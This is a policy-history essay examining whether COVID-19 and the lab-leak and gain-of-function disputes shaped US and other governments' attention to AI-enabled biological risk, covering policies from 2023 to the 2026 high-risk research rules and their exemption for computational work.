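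*Why we're scared of AI and not scared enough of bio risks*, an April 2023 article from Vox's Future Perfect newsletter, argued that the United States was already neglecting the next pandemic. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 killed about 3,000 people, the country invaded Afghanistan and Iraq and permanently changed air travel. COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans, but according to the article, the country had done almost nothing to prevent another pandemic, and Congress had done little to fund preparations.

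The article suggested that the early restrictions might be to blame. They had become so unpopular that people often reacted with hostility to warnings about avoiding another pandemic. If so, vivid memories of COVID-19 made some voters less willing to support action. According to the availability heuristic, people who remember a disaster will think another one more likely, but they will not necessarily want the same response again.

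By contrast, AI had suddenly become a mainstream concern. In March 2023 a reporter read the White House press secretary a warning that AI would kill everyone on Earth. The article called it "mystifying" that research on making pathogens more dangerous, which might also end civilisation, got so little attention. It attributed the difference mostly to chance, such as who happened to hold office and which messages caught on, but described this explanation as unsatisfying.

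The article discussed AI and engineered disease as separate dangers competing for attention, as the Center for AI Safety's statement did a month later. This is one writer's view, but it suggests that AI was already on the political agenda in spring 2023, before biological risk became a leading concern about it.

### Was AI policy simply cheaper?

These events are a problem for the salience explanation. It would be odd if memories of COVID-19 led governments to act on the risk that a chatbot might help cause a pandemic, but not to prepare for another natural one.

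One possible answer is cost. Vaccine factories and disease surveillance cost billions, and voters see no result when they work. Testing AI models costs far less, and companies can pay for much of it. Suppose a government is moderately worried about both AI and natural disease, and will spend up to £500 million on each. It would approve a £100 million AI taskforce and reject a £5 billion vaccine programme, even though it fears AI no more than natural disease.

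Most of what governments did in 2023 was indeed cheap. Britain's taskforce began with £100 million for all its work on AI. Markey and Budd asked for assessments and a strategy, and the companies' promises at the White House cost taxpayers nothing. But few of these measures were rules for AI companies. The AGORA policy database, in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, classes Biden's order as applying mainly to the government itself. Agencies therefore did most of the work, though much of it was writing reports and guidelines. The order was also easy to undo, and Donald Trump rescinded it on his first day back in office in January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

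Low cost didn't guarantee action, as Markey and Budd discovered. Cost also doesn't explain why governments neglected the cheap parts of pandemic policy. According to the Vox article, only a few laboratories were making dangerous pathogens more dangerous, so stopping them should have been much easier than slowing a large AI industry.

The journalist Matt Ridley made a similar complaint after Britain's AI summit. In *Virology poses a far greater threat to the world than AI* (2023), he wrote that there was "almost no debate" about regulating risky virology. This was an exaggeration, since the US government issued a new policy on such research the following year. The Trump administration's order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) told officials to revise or replace that policy. Ridley also quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had been asked about synthetic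 biology earlier in 2023. Altman said he did not want "another synthetic pathogen" to cause a pandemic, and was surprised that countries had not coordinated more. He evidently had the pandemic in mind, and he too thought governments had done little about it.

AI policy cost less than pandemic policy, which partly explains why the two differed. AI was also a new subject, with no record of unpopular restrictions and few established policies to defend. Both advantages would have made it easier for governments to act on AI biological risk even if the pandemic had never happened.

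### The anthrax letters of 2001

The anthrax letters killed five people in 2001 and made 17 others ill. Within a few years, federal spending on civilian biodefence rose from several hundred million dollars a year to several billion. In 2004 Congress created Project BioShield, with up to $5.6 billion over ten years to buy treatments and vaccines against biological and other weapons. COVID-19 killed about 200,000 times as many Americans as the letters, but Congress showed much less interest in lasting protection against the next pandemic.

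The first letters arrived only a week after the attacks of 11 September, so nobody can say how much Congress would have spent in response to the letters alone. Congress also did spend trillions of dollars on COVID-19 during the pandemic, mostly on relief. But the 11 September attacks were deliberate too, so the contrast still suggests that governments make lasting changes more reliably in response to an enemy than to a large number of deaths.

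The Epidemic Intelligence Service, a corps of federal disease investigators, is an older example. Officials justified its creation during the Korean War as a defence against biological attack, but its work over the next half-century was mostly on ordinary disease. Kosal cites a review of its first 50 years, which found that less than 0.7 per cent of its investigations involved terrorism or intentional injury.

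The 2023 warnings were about enemies as well, since Amodei and the two senators talked about people who would misuse AI. This could explain why AI biological risk interested officials who had neglected pandemic preparedness. It would also mean that the warnings drew on a fear of attack that long predated COVID-19.

Markey and Budd wanted to give the work on AI to the Assistant Secretary for Preparedness and Response. Congress created that post in the 2006 preparedness law, after the anthrax letters and Hurricane Katrina, so the United States had an official responsible for biological attacks well before COVID-19. A government without such an official might have been slower to see why chatbots were a matter for its health department.

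### Countries the pandemic hit hard

Governments' concern about AI and biology did not closely match their countries' COVID-19 death rates, which is evidence against the pandemic having driven that concern. The United States and Britain, which both had many deaths, were the leading governments on the issue in 2023, and both announced AI safety institutes that November. Italy and Brazil recorded about as many deaths per head, and Bulgaria recorded far more, but none of the three took a similar role on AI biological risk. Japan and Singapore had much lower death rates, and both set up AI safety institutes in 2024.

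Concern extended beyond the leading governments. Twenty-eight countries, including Italy and Brazil, signed the British summit's declaration, which named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of particular concern. But signing a host's declaration takes much less conviction than paying scientists to test models, so it is a poor measure of how worried each government was.

The European Union provides a better test, because its AI law was proposed during the pandemic and amended after ChatGPT's release. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, much of Europe was still under COVID-19 restrictions, yet disease was not a central concern of the proposal, which concentrated on uses of AI such as hiring, credit scoring and facial recognition. The final law does refer to biological risks, as Peppin (2025) notes, among the "systemic risks" of general-purpose models, but legislators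 added the rules on systemic risk only after ChatGPT's release.

Besides high death rates, the United States and Britain both had leading AI companies (OpenAI and Anthropic are American, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London) and biosecurity specialists who were used to advising governments. These similarities fit the pattern better than death rates do, but it isn't clear which of them mattered. A country with leading AI companies would probably pay more attention to every danger from AI, biological or not. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to measure what share of each government's AI safety work concerned biology, and see whether it was higher where COVID-19 had killed more people or where specialists had more influence.

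## What the lab-leak and gain-of-function disputes added

Governments mostly left COVID-19 out of the reasons they gave for acting on AI and biology in 2023. But the pandemic had intensified two disputes about research, one over whether a laboratory accident caused it and the other over gain-of-function research. Such research gives an organism new or stronger properties, and the dispute is about experiments that could make a pathogen more transmissible or deadly. Both disputes concern harm that people cause, which is closer to AI biological uplift than a natural outbreak is.

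The lab-leak and gain-of-function disputes seem to have influenced AI policy in two modest ways. The gain-of-function dispute gave work to some of the specialists who later tested chatbots, and anger about a possible lab leak probably helped DNA screening survive the change of president in 2025. There is much less evidence that either dispute made officials want to restrict AI models.

### Bird flu and the first gain-of-function dispute

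In 2011 two research teams, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. A US advisory board asked journals to leave out the details but later supported publishing revised papers, and both appeared in 2012. Supporters thought the work would help people recognise a dangerous strain early. Critics said that an accident, or someone copying the experiments, could cause a pandemic.

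The US government issued its first rules on such research in 2012 and added requirements for universities in 2014. After safety lapses at federal laboratories that summer, it paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and began reviewing proposals case by case. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) points out that "gain of function" also covers a lot of research that isn't high-risk, which is one reason the two sides often argue about different things.

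During the pause, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) hired the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to assess the risks and benefits of the research. Anthropic approached the same consultancy in 2023 to test its models. Tom Inglesby, who later warned about chatbots and "Covid-times-10", joined a call in 2014 for a moratorium on experiments designed to create new pandemic pathogens. Both had worked on the risk of human-made pandemics well before COVID-19, which supports the expert-entry explanation.

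The bird flu dispute was also partly about whether publishing a result could be dangerous in itself, and chatbots raised that question again. The warning from Soice and colleagues depended on scientists first identifying viruses that could cause a pandemic. On this view, risky virology produces dangerous knowledge and AI spreads it, so anyone who worries about the research has a reason to worry about AI. This is the most direct argument from gain-of-function research to AI, and it does not depend on COVID-19 having come from a lab.

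### How the lab-leak hypothesis became respectable

In February 2020, 27 scientists published a statement in *The Lancet* condemning "conspiracy theories" that COVID-19 did not have a natural origin. A year later Facebook was still removing posts that called the virus man-made. Opinion shifted in May 2021, when 18 scientists wrote in *Science* that both a natural and a laboratory origin remained viable. Biden ordered his intelligence review that month, and Facebook stopped removing the posts.

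The review left the agencies divided, and they still are. The FBI favours a laboratory origin with moderate confidence. The Energy Department reached the same view in 2023 and the CIA in January 2025, both with low confidence. In their last full published tally, in 2023, four other agencies and the National Intelligence Council favoured a natural origin, also with low confidence. The agencies agreed that nobody had developed the virus as a biological weapon.

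The scientific evidence is incomplete for both an animal origin and a laboratory accident. Many of the earliest known patients had links to a Wuhan market that sold live animals, or lived near it, and samples from the market contained genetic material from both the virus and animals that can catch it. But nobody has found an animal that was infected before the outbreak. The Wuhan Institute of Virology studied related bat viruses, but nobody has shown that it had this virus before the outbreak. In June 2025 an advisory group to the World Health Organization concluded that the available evidence favoured an animal origin. The group could not rule out a laboratory accident, because China had not supplied the information it needed.

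People on both sides often sound more certain than this evidence allows. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) lists COVID-19 among the outbreaks that laboratory accidents "likely caused". The Fierce Biotech article *Trump's new executive order targets gain-of-function research, citing unsupported 'lab leak' theory* rejects that claim in its headline.

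The lab-leak dispute fits the timing of the alarm about AI better than the pandemic itself does. By early 2023 COVID-19 had mostly left the news, but the dispute over its origin was still in it. The Energy Department's change of view became public that February, and two days later the FBI's director publicly backed a laboratory origin. In March Congress voted unanimously to declassify intelligence on the subject. Gryphon was beginning its work for AI developers in the same weeks. The dispute could therefore have kept the idea of a human-made pandemic in people's minds as they were discovering chatbots.

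There is little evidence that these disputes made decision-makers more concerned about biological risk from AI. Sam Altman's remark about "another synthetic pathogen" implies that COVID-19 was synthetic, but he may have been speaking loosely. The reasons given in that year's bills and orders had nothing to do with a laboratory accident.

### Belief in a man-made virus

Many people suspected a human-made virus before COVID-19 had become a catastrophe in their own country. Geldsetzer (2020), in *Use of Rapid Online Surveys to Assess People's Perceptions*, surveyed almost 3,000 adults in each of the United States and Britain between 23 February and 2 March 2020. In the United States, 23.9 per cent thought it at least slightly likely that a government or terrorist organisation had developed the virus as a bioweapon, as did 18.4 per cent in Britain. Yet 61 per cent of the Americans expected no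 more than 500 deaths in their country by the end of the year, so the suspicion can't have come from living through a disaster.

Abbasi-Kangevari, Kolahi and colleagues (2021), in *Public Knowledge, Attitudes, and Practices Related to COVID-19 in Iran*, found more suspicion a few weeks later. Of 12,332 Iranians who answered an online questionnaire, 24.1 per cent rated the likelihood that someone had manufactured the virus for bioterrorism as "very high", and another 23.7 per cent as "high". The questionnaire spread through social media, so people who followed rumours there may have been more likely to answer it. Geldsetzer matched his respondents to the population by age, sex and ethnicity, but they were volunteers from an online panel.

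The idea that COVID-19 came from a laboratory went from a minority view among Americans in 2020 to a clear majority view three years later. In March 2020, 29 per cent told the Pew Research Center that the virus had been made in a laboratory, and most of these thought it had been made on purpose. Later polls were mostly about a leak. In a Politico and Harvard poll in the summer of 2021, 52 per cent thought the virus had leaked from a laboratory, and by March 2023 about two-thirds told YouGov that a laboratory origin was probably true. The questions differ too much to measure the change precisely, particularly because a natural virus can also escape from a laboratory that is studying it.

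Chapman University's figure for fear of biological warfare barely changed between January 2021 and spring 2023. If belief in a laboratory origin had made people afraid of attack, that fear should have grown along with the belief. National averages could hide a change among people who became convinced of a leak, but the simplest reading is that most Americans who blamed a laboratory were thinking of an accident. They could want stricter laboratories without thinking about chatbots.

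### Where research policy met AI policy

The US policies and speeches of 2024 to 2026 are the best place to look for an argument that leads from laboratory accidents to controls on AI:

| Date | Text | Danger emphasised | Treatment of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Policy on dangerous research | Accidents and misuse | Voluntary oversight of some computer models |
| May 2025 | Executive order on biological research | Risky experiments, especially abroad | None |
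| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Malicious actors | Testing of AI models, and DNA screening |
| September 2025 | Trump's speech to the United Nations | Reckless experiments and biological weapons | A tool for enforcing a treaty |
| July 2026 | New policy on dangerous research | Risky experiments and foreign research | Monitoring, with most purely computational work exempt |

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) replaced the rules of 2012, 2014 and 2017. Its binding parts covered laboratory work, but a short section of voluntary guidance encouraged institutions to oversee computer models, including AI, that could directly enable the design of a pathogen with pandemic potential. Officials attributed the guidance to rapid progress in computational biology and did not cite an accident. According to the Johns Hopkins center, the policy followed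 more than two years of discussion, so work on it began before ChatGPT existed. AI therefore looks like an addition to a policy that was already being developed.

Even this voluntary guidance had little chance to work. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May Trump signed his order on biological research, which gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy. On 7 May, NIH withdrew its instructions for applying it, although universities had already prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025).

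The White House used COVID-19 to justify Trump's order, accusing the Biden administration of recklessness in funding research abroad "even after COVID-19 revealed the risk of such practices". The order also called for a strategy on privately funded research, which earlier policies had not covered. It never mentions AI, though that strategy would have been a natural place to bring in AI companies.

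Two months later, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which has a section headed "Invest in Biosecurity" directly after one on testing advanced models for national security risks. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* quotes the plan's warning that AI could create "new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens". The plan therefore focused on attackers, whereas the order had focused on careless scientists.

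However, both documents call for DNA screening. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, Trump's order on biological research renewed the DNA-screening condition from Biden's revoked AI order, and the AI plan has provisions that mirror it. The measure thus moved from an AI order to an order about laboratories and back to an AI plan within six months.

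Trump connected the pandemic, biological weapons and AI at the United Nations on 23 September 2025, but he presented AI as a remedy rather than a danger. In NewsNation's *Trump announces AI project to enforce bioweapons rules*, he blames "reckless experiments overseas" for the pandemic, then promises an AI system to verify that countries are obeying the Biological Weapons Convention. The speech moved from a supposed accident to deliberate weapons within a few sentences, a connection that is easier to make if one believes scientists caused COVID-19 than if one believes the pandemic was natural.

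Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, noted in December that the administration had taken no further action since the speech. Some experts on the treaty think true verification may be impossible, because the same equipment can make a medicine or a weapon, and an observer can't immediately tell which is intended. Experts disagree about how much AI could help, but none expects it to solve the problem alone. Fluegel still thought the speech was useful as a political signal, because the United States had resisted verification since 2001.

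### The strictest laboratory policy and its exemption for AI

The replacement for the 2024 policy arrived in July 2026, more than ten months late. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, and institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls the ban the first explicit prohibition of its kind. The Standard's *US curbs virus research Trump blamed for Covid pandemic* (2026) links the policy to the administration's claim about a lab leak in China.

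This policy was the obvious place to turn anger about laboratories into controls on AI, but the government exempted purely computational research, even when scientists use it to design new biological agents. The ban applies once somebody proposes to make a dangerous agent that came out of such work. A group of officials will monitor developments where biology and AI meet, but the policy gives it no power to restrict them.

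The exemption excludes only computational research that involves an "entity of concern", meaning certain foreign countries, institutions and people. An American university may use AI to design a virus on a computer, but the same project could be forbidden if it had a partner in China.

There are reasonable grounds for treating a design more leniently than a virus, since a design can't infect anyone and researchers also use computational biology to develop vaccines. The government may also have preferred to deal with AI through separate policies. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the administration was promoting AI for biotechnology through its Genesis Mission. But the exemption shows that officials could be very worried about gain-of-function research without wanting to limit AI. The HHS announcement of the policy,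 *Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, gives reasons for it without mentioning AI.

### Did anger about a lab leak keep biology on Trump's agenda?

AI biological risk remained part of federal policy under the Trump administration, even though the administration came into office hostile to AI regulation. Anger about a possible lab leak may be part of the reason. Many Republicans who distrusted rules for technology companies already believed that reckless biological research had killed more than a million Americans, so they did not need persuading that a human-made pandemic was possible.

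The history of DNA screening is the best evidence for this. The White House cited COVID-19 to justify the order that revived screening, and without that order the AI plan would have had no recent Republican policy to copy.

The dispute also created some unusual alliances in Congress. In the Brookings Institution's *Building Resilience* (2025), Democratic senator Gary Peters describes Republican Rand Paul, who chairs their committee, as a partner on biosecurity with a particular interest in risky research. Peters also says that AI and biology now come up together constantly. His own interest in biosecurity goes back to a law he passed in Michigan in 1998 against the use of biological agents, so Paul is the better example of what the dispute added. The pending Risky Research Review Act would create a board to review federally funded research, but it would not regulate AI models.

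Some officials saw a practical connection between lab leaks and AI. A former senior health official from the Trump administration told Axios in August 2026 that more laboratories than before were doing this kind of research, and that AI let people with limited experience attempt experiments with a better chance of success. If more inexperienced people did risky experiments, there would be more accidents, even if none of them intended harm. This argument hasn't been prominent in the government's main policies.

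Advice from biosecurity specialists is a serious rival explanation for why biology remained a concern in AI policy. In March 2025 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) asked the administration to develop biosecurity tests for AI models and to preserve the DNA-screening framework. NTI also asked for stronger screening. The AI plan included both model testing and screening. Officials might have adopted both without this advice, but the plan's warning about malicious actors is much closer to the specialists' usual argument than to Trump's complaints about Wuhan.

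The plan also covered hacking, a risk unrelated to the lab-leak dispute. An administration that disliked most AI regulation could still accept tests for threats to national security, and biological weapons would qualify as such a threat even without the dispute.

Another reason for doubt is that officials missed the early August 2025 deadline that Trump's order set for a revised screening framework. Anger about the pandemic's origin may have put DNA screening in the order, but it did not lead officials to meet the deadline. I think that anger helped DNA screening survive and contributed much less to the testing of AI models.

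### The case that the disputes got in the way

Others think the dispute over COVID-19's origin made AI's biological risks harder to address. In *The next pandemic virus could be built using AI*, published in The Hill, Arya Rao, Al Ozonoff and Pardis Sabeti, who study genomics, AI and infectious disease, wrote that the controversy had "diverted our attention" from the danger of an engineered pandemic. They said it had also made the value of virology a political question just when the country needed more research to defend itself.

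Their article does use an unexpected laboratory result to argue that AI is dangerous, but that result came in 2001, when Australian scientists unintentionally made an animal virus much deadlier. The three thought AI and newer genetic tools made such results easier to produce, by accident or on purpose. Even so, they asked for better disease surveillance, vaccines and treatments, and did not propose limits on AI models. Their argument did not depend on where COVID-19 came from, and they plainly wished people would spend less time on that question.

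Pew found that the share of Americans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell from 87 per cent in April 2020 to 73 per cent in autumn 2023, then rose to 76 per cent a year later. The fall was much steeper among Republicans. Arguments over masks, school closures and vaccines probably explain much of it, so the lab-leak dispute can't explain the whole decline. But warnings about AI and viruses usually come from scientists, and people who think virologists covered up the cause of one pandemic have a reason to discount their warnings about another.

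The dispute also gave people someone other than AI companies to blame. Trump's order and the 2026 policy place their heaviest restrictions on laboratories, universities and foreign researchers, and the White House attacked the Biden administration by name. AI companies are hardly mentioned. Even under the remedy everyone seems to support, mandatory screening of DNA orders, the companies that sell DNA would do most of the work. Altman and Amodei signed an open letter calling for such screening in June 2026, according to Nextgov, and warned that AI could erode the barriers to biological weapons.

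This objection is persuasive about where the blame went, but less so about polarisation. If the disputes had made biosecurity toxic to Republicans, the Trump administration would hardly have included it in the AI plan, and Paul would have been an unlikely partner for Peters. Polarisation seems to have damaged virologists and international health bodies more than the people who warn about biological weapons. It may even have helped AI biosecurity, since a politician could support testing chatbots without taking a side in the lab-leak dispute.

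### Evidence that could settle the question

The drafts of Trump's gain-of-function order from January to May 2025 would be the most useful documents. If officials added DNA screening to prevent another laboratory accident, anger about COVID-19 explains why it survived. If they had already decided to restore the screening rule from Biden's order, or took it from the specialists' submissions in March, Trump's order was only a convenient place to put it. Drafts of the AI plan could similarly show whether its biosecurity section came from people who had investigated the lab leak or from people who tested models.

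Researchers could also use congressional records to check whether the legislators who demanded investigations of the Wuhan laboratory in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT's release, were more likely than similar members of their own party to sponsor bills on AI and biology from 2023 onwards. If they were no more likely, the dispute probably did little to make politicians care about AI. A finding that they were less likely would support the claim that the dispute diverted them.

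Federal agencies have until mid-January 2027 to publish their guidance on the new research policy, and the group monitoring AI and biology may eventually make recommendations. If a proposal to oversee AI design tools cited the danger of laboratory accidents, it would be the first clear case of the lab-leak dispute leading to controls on AI. Keeping the exemption for computational work while tightening only the rules on laboratories and foreign partners would strengthen the case that the dispute drew attention away from AI companies.
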